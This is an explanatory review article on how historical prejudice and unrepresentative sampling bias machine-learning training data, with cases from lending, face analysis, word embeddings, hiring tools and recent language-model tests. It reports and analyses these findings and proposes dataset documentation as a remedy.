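# Representation bias from historical prejudice in training data, and dataset documentation as a remedy

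## Training data, populations and the meanings of bias

Machine learning builds software from examples. To sort loan applications, a bank's programmers can give an algorithm a large file of past cases and their outcomes, called the training data, instead of writing out the rules themselves. The algorithm finds a rule that fits those cases. This rule, called a model, then makes predictions about new applicants.

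Training data about people mostly come from records kept for other purposes, such as bank files, medical notes, police reports and web pages. These records can leave out a group, contain unfair judgements of its members, or accurately describe a society that treated them unfairly. A model that fits the records well will tend to reproduce these patterns. Historical prejudice here means past or present unfair treatment of a group that affects who appears in the records, how others judge them, or what facts there are to record. Representation bias is the resulting distortion in how a dataset portrays the group. Since about 2018, researchers have proposed dataset documentation as a remedy, meaning a structured account of what a dataset contains, how its makers produced it and what others should use it for. Its best-known form is the datasheet, a set of questions that a dataset's creators answer.

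### One loan dataset from start to finish

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) explain how a model is built using the example of a hypothetical loan-approval system, in which people make choices at every step.

The team must first decide whom the data should describe. This target population might be everyone in the state where the lender will use the system, everyone who has applied for a loan before, or everyone with a credit card. A person who has always dealt in cash belongs to the state's population but probably to neither of the narrower ones. Since the team cannot record everybody, it takes a sample, perhaps from public records or a survey. After release, the lender will apply the model to a different set of people, whom Suresh and Guttag call the use population, and they may not resemble the sample. Sampling skew is a mismatch between the make-up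 of the dataset and that of the people the system will serve.

For each person in the sample, the team records debt history, number of credit cards, income and occupation as features, the inputs the model uses to make predictions. It also records a label, the answer the model learns to predict. Suresh and Guttag suggest using whether the person received a loan in the past, repaid one, or both. Receiving a loan reflects a loan officer's decision, whereas repayment reflects the borrower's behavior and is recorded only for people whose loans an officer had approved.

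The lender wants to know whether an applicant is creditworthy, which neither label quite records. Lenders cannot observe creditworthiness directly, so they use a proxy measure, a recorded quantity that stands in for an unobservable one, such as a credit score. In criminal justice, arrests are a well-known proxy for crime. A proxy measure treats groups alike only if it has the same relationship to the unobserved quantity in every group. Arrests do not meet this condition where police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another.

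The team then cleans the file, perhaps by estimating missing credit histories, merging detailed medical specialities into "physician" and rescaling incomes to run from 0 to 1. In Suresh and Guttag's illustration, the team splits 1,000 people's records into 600 for training, 100 for validation (comparing candidate models) and 300 for a final test.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty for wrong answers, commonly cross-entropy. If the model assigns probability *p* to a person's recorded answer, the penalty for that person is −ln *p*, which is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. The algorithm searches for the model with the lowest average penalty over the 600 records. The penalty does not depend on where the answers came from. If the label is the officer's decision and a prejudiced officer turned down a sound applicant, a model that rates the applicant as sound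 receives a larger penalty than one that rates the applicant as unsound.

The test on the 300 remaining records measures how well the model does on people outside its training data. Applicants will care most about false negatives (deserving people the model would refuse), and lenders about false positives (people who get a loan and fail to repay). A single error rate can hide differences between groups. If 30 of the 300 people belong to a minority group, and the model is wrong about 12 of them and 18 of the other 270, its overall error rate is 10%, but its error rate for the minority is 40%. Breaking the results down by group would expose that gap but not prejudice in the labels, because the same officers labeled the test records. A model that copied those officers perfectly would get a perfect score.

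Finally, the team picks a threshold that turns the model's score into a yes or a no, and the lender starts using the system. Its decisions then affect the next dataset, because an applicant it refuses leaves no repayment history with that lender that could show the refusal was wrong.

### Protected attributes, and what a system can do to people

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids basing certain decisions. In American lending, the main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress first passed to remedy discrimination against women. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the advocacy group the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), lists age, race, colour, religion, national origin and sex among the attributes the Act covers. The loan team can delete those columns, but other inputs can still reveal the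 same information. An input from which someone could guess a protected attribute is called a proxy feature. Where neighbourhoods or schools divide along racial lines, an address or a degree will often be one.

Researchers call it allocative harm when a system unfairly withholds a resource or an opportunity from a group, and representational harm when it stereotypes or demeans a group. The terms go back to a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and two colleagues. In a keynote the same year, Crawford gave the hypothetical case of a bank whose software keeps denying mortgages to women (covered in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*).

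In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). According to the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate of the applicant's school until September 2017. This rate is a federal measure of how often loans associated with a school go into default. The office alleged that using it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalized in approvals and loan terms. Earnest denies the allegations and admitted nothing in settling, so no court has tested them, and they don't include a figure for the size of the gap.

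The default rate worked as a proxy for race. The office did not allege that the federal figures were wrong, but applicants were being judged on the record of other people who had gone to the same school. People had chosen that model's variables and weights by hand, so an algorithm did not discover the link. The office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, partly or wholly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Until 2018, the company's underwriters had been free to overrule the software. This allegation is closer to the problem of inherited data, because replicating past decisions means using "received a loan" as the label.

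American law on such cases has since become unsettled. The dispute is over disparate impact, which is liability for a practice that is neutral on its face but falls harder on a protected group. In a rule issued on 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that the Act does not recognise such liability, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, its official page for the Act's main regulation. The rule took effect in July. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement for NCLC, which represents them.

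Representational harm can occur without anyone's application being refused. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on language software, cites a test in which software translated "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Hungarian and back into English. The result was "She is a nurse. He is a doctor." Hungarian has one pronoun for both sexes, so the software had to supply a gender when translating back into English, and it followed the stereotype. The forms of representational harm listed in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) also include demeaning, erasing and alienating groups, denying people the chance to identify themselves, and treating social categories as if they were fixed by nature.

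*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) argues that image and language systems are less prone to allocative harm because they aren't typically used to allocate jobs or loans. But representational harm can also lead to allocative harm. Crawford's own example was Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The association is demeaning in itself, and an employer who looks up a candidate's name may act on it.

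### What "bias" means

In statistics, bias is a property of an estimation method. Suppose the lender estimates the average income of all its applicants from online applications alone, and online applicants earn $3,000 more than applicants in general. The estimate will be about $3,000 too high however many online applications the lender adds. That gap, the expected value of the estimate minus the true value, is the bias. The definition does not depend on who gains or loses. Machine-learning researchers use the word in another neutral sense. Bender and Friedman noted in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018) that in their field it can refer to constraints on what an algorithm can learn, which may keep it from finding a pattern or help it find one faster.

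The standard definition of bias in the moral sense comes from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 1996 that computer systems are biased when they "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people or groups and in favour of others. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, a workshop report by Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996), counts discrimination as unfair when it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Under this definition, a lender that turns away everyone who defaulted on a loan last month is not biased, because it discriminates systematically but on a ground most people would think reasonable. A server fault that loses one woman's application is not bias either, because it treats her badly but not systematically.

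Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by its source. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that predate the system, and it can enter the system without anyone intending it. Bender and Friedman give the example of software for judging the tone of reviews, which rated Mexican restaurants lower than others with similar star ratings because the word "Mexican" had tended to appear near negative words in the text used to build it. Technical bias arises from design decisions and the limits of equipment. The workshop report describes voting machines that placed the ballot above the eye level of short voters, who were disproportionately women. Emergent bias appears only when a system is in use, if the users or their values differ from those the designers expected. For instance, American educational software that rewarded competition put pupils from more cooperative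 cultures at a disadvantage.

The loan system could have all of these. Officers' past prejudice in the labels would be pre-existing bias. A crude method of filling in missing credit histories that marks down people with short ones could be technical bias. Emergent bias might follow if a lender used a model built on long-settled residents in a town of recent immigrants. Historical prejudice is mainly pre-existing bias. But the hardest word in the definition is "unfairly", and readers have to judge what it means because they can't calculate it from the 1,000 records. A file with no statistical bias may therefore still produce a system that is morally biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense.

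### Two senses of "representation bias"

Writers on datasets use "representation bias" to mean that some groups are missing or scarce in the data. Suresh and Guttag say it occurs when the sample under-represents part of the population and the model then performs poorly for some of the people it serves. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which surveys ways to detect and repair the problem, defines it in nearly the same terms and lists historical discrimination as one of several causes.

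Writers on language software often use "representation bias" to mean bias in how a group is portrayed. Sun and colleagues, following Crawford, say that it occurs when systems detract from a group's social identity, and *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) repeats the definition. The two usages overlap, since Sun and colleagues count under-representation as one of four forms of the problem, along with denigration, stereotyping and poor recognition. Readers of both literatures can easily take a remedy for one kind of bias as a remedy for the other.

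A single loan dataset could under-represent one group and distort its portrayal of another. If only 6 of the 600 training records belong to farm workers, the model has too few examples to learn about them well. This is under-representation, and it can happen even when farm workers really are 1% of the population. If the loan officers' notes describe married women as dependants of their husbands, the dataset can give a distorted picture of women even if it includes them in full numbers. From here on, "representation bias" covers both problems, though Suresh and Guttag use the term only for under-representation.

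How to repair such a file depends on what is wrong with it. If farm workers are missing, the lender should add their records. If the problem is the officers' judgements, or unequal incomes that the file records correctly, more records gathered in the same way may only repeat it. Researchers disagree about how often each diagnosis is right, and about whether describing data does any good. The Massachusetts settlement requires Earnest to keep an inventory of the data it uses to train and test each lending model, and advocates of datasheets want dataset creators to disclose much more. Critics of datasheets doubt that many people will read them, or build anything differently after doing so.

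## The view that biased data are a sampling problem

On the simplest account of biased data, a system fails a group because its makers gathered too few examples of that group, and they can fix it by gathering more. Suresh and Guttag describe a hypothetical case in which this works. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks, and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the records include too few women who had heart attacks, so she adds records of more such women and retrains the model. It then does better for women, without any change to the labels or the algorithm.

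Scarcity harms a group because each group affects the average penalty in proportion to its size. Suppose that, for the 600 loan records with 6 farm workers, one rule gives a penalty 0.1 lower than another rule for each of the other 594 people, but 2 higher for each farm worker. Its total penalty is 59.4 lower for the others and 12 higher for the farm workers, so the algorithm selects it even though it is worse for farm workers. With 300 farm workers and 300 others, its total would be 30 lower for the others and 600 higher for the farm workers, so the algorithm would reject it.

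Small samples also reduce accuracy where there is no such trade-off, because one unusual borrower among six can change the pattern. The typical error in an average estimated from *n* people shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, so increasing the sample from 6 people to 600 makes the error about ten times smaller.

### Three routes to too few examples

Suresh and Guttag list three ways a dataset can under-represent a group. First, a team can define the wrong population. Data that represent Boston well may not represent Indianapolis, and data from Boston 30 years ago probably do not represent Boston today. Second, a group can be a small part of the right population. In a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, perhaps 5% are pregnant, so the model will have less data about them to learn from, even if the team samples carefully. Third, the sampling can be uneven. Data on an infectious disease may exist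 only for patients who seemed ill enough to need further screening, which leaves out the mild cases.

Each problem needs a different fix. The Boston team should collect data in Indianapolis, and the disease researchers should test people who never came in for screening. The team with too few pregnant people has to include more of them than their share of the population, which is incompatible with the view that data should mirror society. Suresh and Guttag add that fixing the sample makes sense only if the features and labels are already acceptable.

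### Where ImageNet's photographs came from

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs, first released in 2009, that researchers have used to train many image classifiers. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web-address data and accompanying text to work out which countries its images came from. Of the images they could locate, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They also located about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images, another large collection. More than 32% of these came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe.

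To measure the effect, Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures online that matched given labels and came from a community they identified with. A classifier trained on ImageNet was likely to label pictures of Indian bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour, and labelled some as cloth, academic gowns or vestments. In every case the researchers examined, the face influenced the label more than the clothes or any other part of the picture. They also compared web photographs from different countries, using a classifier trained on Open Images. Its confidence was consistently high for American bridegrooms and much lower for Ethiopian and Pakistani ones, though some other categories showed little difference between countries.

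These results are better evidence that unrepresentative sampling causes the bias than that more representative data would fix it. Shankar and colleagues reported the classifiers' confidence but not their error rates by country, and they did not retrain a classifier on more Indian photographs to see whether it improved. They also did not blame ImageNet's makers, who had built an academic benchmark and tried to make it diverse. Developers in poorer countries use such collections because the collections are free and building a new one is expensive, which is the Boston and Indianapolis problem on a world scale.

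### Gender Shades and the re-audit

The best-known evidence for the sampling view comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women: 7.4% of the people in Adience, a 2014 benchmark, and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2015.

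Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because women hold many of the seats and because skin tone differs so much between the two regions. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and they counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set. In April and May 2017 the programs misclassified these shares of each group:

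| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Differences in image quality might have produced this pattern, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. South Africa's portraits allowed a check because they were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included many people with lighter skin and many with darker skin. In these portraits, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women but none of the men or lighter-skinned women.

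The make-up of the older benchmarks helps explain why such errors went unnoticed. A program that misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and nobody else would lose only about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy on a test set with Adience's proportions, and 1.5 points on one with IJB-A's. But the benchmarks cannot show why the programs made the errors. The companies did not say in their documentation what training data they had used, so Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest that dark skin often goes together with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were scarce in those data.

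Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points. IBM's program still misclassified about 17% of darker-skinned women. Among companies the first audit had not covered, Amazon misclassified 31.37% of them and Kairos 22.5%. The contrast suggests that public naming prompted the improvements, but there are no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so their rate of progress is unknown.

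The speed of the improvement fits the sampling view, because a company can add faces to its training data within months. But the companies did not publish enough detail to show how much of the gain came from new data.

### Face analysis now

Those audits are now eight and nine years old, and more recent results are mixed. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on faces generated by two versions of Stable Diffusion. InsightFace correctly classified only 39.5% of the Black women from the older version and 58.5% of those from the newer one. DeepFace's figures were 32.5% and 58.5%. FairFace, which was trained on photographs balanced by race, correctly classified at least 95.5% of the women in every racial category. The sampling view predicts FairFace's higher accuracy, though the three classifiers differ in other ways and the faces were not of real women.

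A shortage of Black women in the training data is unlikely to explain everything in that study. Across all races, InsightFace correctly classified 76.2% of the women the generator had drawn as "intelligent" and 32.8% of those drawn as "unintelligent". Audits of other groups also find gaps. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that two commercial programs were about 7 and 4 percentage points less accurate at recognising gender in people with Down syndrome than in a control group, and that the error rate was high for men with Down syndrome.

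Face recognition is a separate task, in which an algorithm determines whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 NIST found that rates of false positives, where an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Rates of false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person, often varied by less than a factor of 3. When algorithms searched a database of American police photographs, false positives were more common for African American women, and such errors could lead to false accusations. Some algorithms avoided the problem, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

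Accuracy has improved since then, and the best systems now do far better than those of 2017, but a buyer can still easily pick a bad one. A 2026 NIST presentation reports "broad durable gains" in matching between 2017 and 2026, using one long-standing developer's algorithms as its example, and warns about customers who still run old versions. NIST's web page *FRTE Demographics*, whose table was last updated in March 2025, summarises how each algorithm's error rates vary by age, sex and race. Age estimation has also improved for some groups that earlier systems served badly. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that Innovatrics had cut its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years.

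### Balanced images, with consent

Many developers who wanted more faces have copied photographs from the web without asking the people in them. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, which Sony AI researchers published in *Nature* in 2025, links this practice to legal trouble over privacy and intellectual property, and to the alteration or withdrawal of prominent datasets.

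The Sony team built an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), from more than 10,000 images of people who had consented to take part. AIhub's interview with the project's leader, *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), describes it as the first public, globally diverse and consent-based set of human images for evaluating bias across many vision tasks. According to Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025), the set is demographically balanced and the team paid for the images. The images also vary in camera, lighting and distance, so an auditor can try to separate failures on dark skin from failures in dim light. Buolamwini and Gebru could do this only roughly, using the South African portraits.

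FHIBE is mainly used to measure gaps. The version of ImageNet that researchers commonly use for training has about 1.2 million images, more than a hundred times as many as FHIBE. Obtaining consent and paying people on that scale would cost far more, so for now a developer who finds a gap with FHIBE will probably need to get most of the examples to close it from other sources.

### The exchange between LeCun and Gebru

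In June 2020 two prominent researchers argued on Twitter about how much of the bias in AI systems comes from the training data. The argument was about PULSE, software from Duke University that takes a blurred image of a face and generates a sharp one that would match the input if blurred. When a user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it produced a white man. VentureBeat reported that it also turned Muhammad Ali white.

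Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that PULSE made everyone look white because its underlying network had learned from mainly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades* and then a leader of Google's ethical AI team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) reports that she was tired of a framing that many scholars had already tried to correct.

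LeCun then qualified his claim, in posts that Andrey Kurenkov collected for The Gradient. He wrote that he would have said "only" if he had thought data were the sole cause, and that he had been talking about this particular system. He named five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective it optimises and the way people deploy it. He still held that data had become the primary cause, because modern networks derive their own features from raw inputs, whereas designers used to choose them by hand. He thought the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category appears in training.

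In the loan file, this would mean giving equal weight to the average penalty for farm workers and the average penalty for everyone else, so each farm worker would count 99 times as much as any other borrower. The algorithm could no longer neglect the farm workers, but it would still have only six of them to learn from. Critics also replied that equalising is itself a choice about the algorithm. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that if developers trained PULSE on the whole American population, with a penalty based on average error, almost everyone would still come out white. As in the medical dataset in which 5% of people are pregnant, a minority can lose out even when the data are complete and accurate.

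On PULSE itself, the evidence mostly favours LeCun. Its developers added a note to their paper saying that the network they had built on produced white faces much more often than others. They cited a study of artificially generated faces in which 72.6% were white and 10.1% were Black. But Gebru was making a wider claim about harm. In a talk that month she said that many people now understood the need for diverse datasets, but that their understanding stopped short of "social and structural problems". *Gender Shades* had already given the example of African Americans, who were more likely than other people to be stopped by American police and subjected to face recognition searches. Making the software more accurate for them would not change whom the police chose to search.

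Critics also accused LeCun of lecturing an expert on her own subject when he addressed a 17-post thread to Gebru and called for a "non-emotional" discussion. His defenders thought he was arguing in good faith. He later said he was sorry that the way he had communicated had become the story. Gebru replied that it had become the story because it was part of "a pattern of marginalization". LeCun left Twitter a few days later, asking people to stop attacking Gebru and his other critics.

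Suresh and Guttag, who mention the dispute, object that LeCun's sentence treats data as fixed and separate from the people and decisions that produced them, though they do not say it was false. Alongside the heart-attack case, they describe a colleague who is hiring laboratory technicians. He trains a model on résumés and human ratings of candidates, but it rarely predicts that women will be suitable. He adds many more women to the data, with ratings produced in the same way, and the model still predicts that they are unsuitable.

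## The view that accurate data can carry historical prejudice

In Suresh and Guttag's hiring story, adding more women to the data did not help the colleague. The people who rated the candidates may have marked good women down, which is Suresh and Guttag's explanation. Or the ratings may have been accurate, because women in that labour market had had fewer chances to learn the work. That second possibility would be harder to address by repairing the dataset, because the ratings would contain no error to correct.

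### Statistical bias and societal bias

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, distinguish statistical bias from societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the sample used to train a model and the world as it currently is. It includes unrepresentative sampling and measurement error, which does most damage when it is larger for one group than for another. Societal bias consists of objectionable social structures in the world itself, which appear even in representative, accurate data.

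Their examples of statistical bias come from courts and banks. A court may want to predict which arrested people would commit a crime if released before trial. It can learn only from people judges released, since nobody can observe what the others would have done. Bank files have a measurement problem because they include only repayments to formal lenders. Immigrant communities have historically relied more on informal loans, so the files understate how reliably their members repay.

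Mitchell and colleagues then ask whether crime data would be free of bias if crime could be measured perfectly. They answer that it would be in the statistical sense but not in the moral sense, because crime rates reflect societal bias, including in how the law defines crime. If a legislature bans a drug that one group uses and permits an equally harmful drug that another group uses, the first group will have the higher crime rate even in a perfect record of every offence.

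### Where each fault enters

Suresh and Guttag express the same ideas in symbols. *X* stands for the characteristics a team would like to know about people, and *Y* for the outcome it would like to predict. The sampling function *s* selects *n* people from the *N* in the target population. The measurement function *r* then turns *X* into the recorded features *X′*, and a second measurement function, *t*, turns *Y* into the label *Y′*. The team wants to predict *Y* from *X*, but it can only learn to predict *Y′* from *X′*.

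For the laboratory technicians, *Y* is whether someone would do the job well, and *Y′* is the rating a rater gave them. The function *t* is everything that turns *Y* into *Y′*, including the rater's opinion of women. *X* might be skill with the equipment, which *r* reduces to some words on a résumé.

A shortage of examples is a fault in *s*, or in the choice of target population. If the companies in *Gender Shades* had too few dark-skinned women in their training data, that is where their problem lay. Measurement bias is a fault in *r* or *t*. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a factory that inspectors visit more often than others: it will have more recorded mistakes even if its workers are just as careful. What they call historical bias is in neither place. *X* or *Y* is already unequal across the whole population before anyone takes a sample or measures anything. (Their term is narrower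 than "historical prejudice" as used here, which also covers unfair judgements and exclusion from the records.)

The hiring model did not improve because collecting more people in the same way changes only the sample, and the same *r* and *t* still apply to the new people. A team that redesigns its labels when its sample simply has too few women makes the reverse mistake and changes the wrong function.

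### One hiring file with three possible histories

Suppose an employer wants to train a model on records of 800 men and 200 women who applied for a job, each judged "suitable" or "unsuitable" by a recruiter. The employer considers adding records of 600 more women to make the numbers equal. Whether this helps depends on how the records came about.

| Case | Truly suitable: men, women | Labelled suitable: men, women | Where the fault lies | Women labelled suitable after adding 600 |
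|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: few women, correct labels | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | *s* | about 50%, with less random error |
| B: prejudiced recruiters | 50%, 50% | 45%, 30% | *t* | 30% |
| C: unequal schooling | 50%, 35% | 50%, 35% | *Y* itself | 35% |

The sampling view is correct about the file in case A, where the labels are right and half of each group is suitable. The only problem is that a sample of 200 women gives a somewhat imprecise estimate. The standard error of a share *p* among *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 3.5 percentage points for the 200 women and 1.8 for 800 people.

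In case B half of each group is again suitable, but the recruiters passed 90% of the suitable men and only 60% of the suitable women. They passed nobody who was unsuitable. So 360 of the 800 men (45%) and 60 of the 200 women (30%) have a favourable label. If the same recruiters judge another 600 women, they will pass 180 of them, making 240 out of 800, which is still 30%. The standard error falls from 3.2 points to 1.6, but the estimate is still 20 points below the 50% of women who are suitable.

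Training will not correct it either, because the algorithm fits whatever labels it is given. On these labels, a model that gives every woman her group's true chance of 50% has an average penalty of 0.69, while one that gives every woman 30% has a lower average penalty of 0.61.

In case C the recruiters judge every applicant correctly, but girls' schools in the region taught less science than boys' schools, and only 35% of the women are suitable. The file has 70 suitable women out of 200, and with the extra women it would have about 280 out of 800, so the gap would remain even though the records are accurate.

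Nobody could tell case B from case C using the verdicts alone. In case B, prejudiced recruiters labelled 45% of the men and 30% of the women suitable, but fair recruiters would have produced the same labels if those shares of men and women had really been suitable. To tell which case applies, the employer would need information from outside the file, such as the material the recruiters judged or how the women they rejected later did in similar jobs.

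### Prejudice behind errors and absences

Statistical bias and societal bias can overlap, since prejudice can cause both. Case B is measurement error, which Mitchell and colleagues count as statistical bias, but prejudice caused it. They note that the error in using arrests to measure crime can differ by race because of a racist policing system. Similarly, the error in using spending on a patient's care to measure how ill the patient is can differ by group if some groups get less care for the same illness.

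Prejudice can also keep people out of the data. A firm that refused to hire women has no records of how well women did the job. Publishers who rejected a group's books left little of its writing to collect. Mitchell and colleagues mention lenders who discriminate before the application stage, so that some people never apply and are missing even from the records of refusals. The researchers warn that a model can pass a fairness test on the people it is applied to, even though the test does not account for how those people came to be in that group.

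According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American Language, also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE), makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets used to train language models, and filters remove it disproportionately. The paper also cites a finding that reward models, which score a language model's answers during the later stages of its training, often gave lower scores to text in the dialect and were about 4% less accurate on it. Adding more documents in the first stage of training would probably help a model understand the dialect, but would not by itself change those scores.

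### What a century of text preserved

The classic evidence that models learn attitudes from their training text comes from word embeddings, a standard component of language software before today's chatbots. An embedding represents each word as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. An algorithm adjusts the vectors until words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors, so the vector for "France" ends up close to the one for "Italy".

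Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used a separate embedding for each decade of the twentieth century, trained on American books and other texts. They averaged the vectors of words such as "he" and "him" to get a point *m*, and those of the female equivalents to get a point *f*. For the vector *w* of an occupation such as "engineer", they then calculated ‖*w* − *m*‖ − ‖*w* − *f*‖, its distance from the male point minus its distance from the female one. A positive result means the word is closer to the female point.

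In every decade from 1910 to 1990, these scores correlated with the share of women in each occupation, as recorded in the census. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12% female, regardless of the decade. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, as more women entered these occupations, the average score moved towards zero. So far this resembles case C, an accurate record of an unequal labour market.

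In a word embedding trained on text from 1910, the adjectives most closely associated with Asian surnames, compared with White ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". The 1910 embedding fairly summarized how people wrote at the time, but what they wrote slandered Asian people. Whether such data count as accurate therefore depends on whether they are taken as a record of what people wrote or of the people they wrote about.

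Garg and colleagues found something similar for occupations. In a later embedding trained on Google News, the gender associations of jobs were closer to people's stereotypes than to the proportions of women and men doing those jobs. They compared the embedding's gender scores with census data and with ratings of how stereotypically male or female ordinary people considered each job. Separately, the census shares accounted for 41% of the variation in the scores and the stereotype ratings for 66%. In a regression that included both, only the stereotype ratings were statistically significant.

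Photographs can also record how people portray the world rather than how it is. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women looked younger than men in all of these sources, though the US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women at work. In sales, women were older than men in every census year the study covered, but men were older in Google's images.

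The researchers knew the true ages of actors and other celebrities on the film site IMDb, and the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. That gap may accurately reflect an industry that prefers young women, as in case C. The Google images of salespeople, by contrast, misrepresent the workforce. A developer who copied every picture on the web would have a complete sample, but it would still contain both the age gap and the misrepresentation of salespeople.

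In June 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under male or female names. The women it invented were 1.6 years younger than the men and had almost a year less relevant experience. When it scored résumés, it rated older men highest, but it rated young women above young men.

### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

The most famous case of a hiring model that learned from unequal records is Amazon's, which Dastin (2018) described in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. From 2014, Amazon's engineers built 500 models for particular jobs and places to rate applicants from one to five stars. They trained the models on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men, and taught each model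 to recognise some 50,000 terms.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not treating men and women alike for technical jobs. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to be neutral about particular terms, but Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. Any of the 50,000 terms could have served as a proxy for gender.

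Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the gender bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

Dastin does not report what outcome the models learned to predict, so it is unclear which of the three cases this was. If they learned from past hiring decisions, the fault may have been in those decisions or in the unequal chances behind them. If they learned to find people who resembled past applicants, the shortage of women alone could have lowered women's scores, because words that were rare in past applications would have scored badly. In case A, where every applicant has a correct label, a shortage of women makes their scores less reliable but gives no reason for the scores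 to be lower on average. The published facts fit more than one of these accounts, so the tool is weaker evidence about inherited prejudice than its fame suggests.

### Tests of recent language models

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, learn in two stages. In pre-training, they learn to predict words in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers train this "base" model further on examples and ratings they have chosen, partly to stop it from giving prejudiced answers. A test of a finished model measures the combined effect of both stages.

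If models simply inherited the prejudices of their training text, they should discriminate as human employers do. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real American job postings and asked whether to advance each applicant to a phone interview. The two applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 from 2023, showed a similar bias to human employers. It chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often, compared with a gap of 1.6 points in a field experiment with human employers at 108 large companies.

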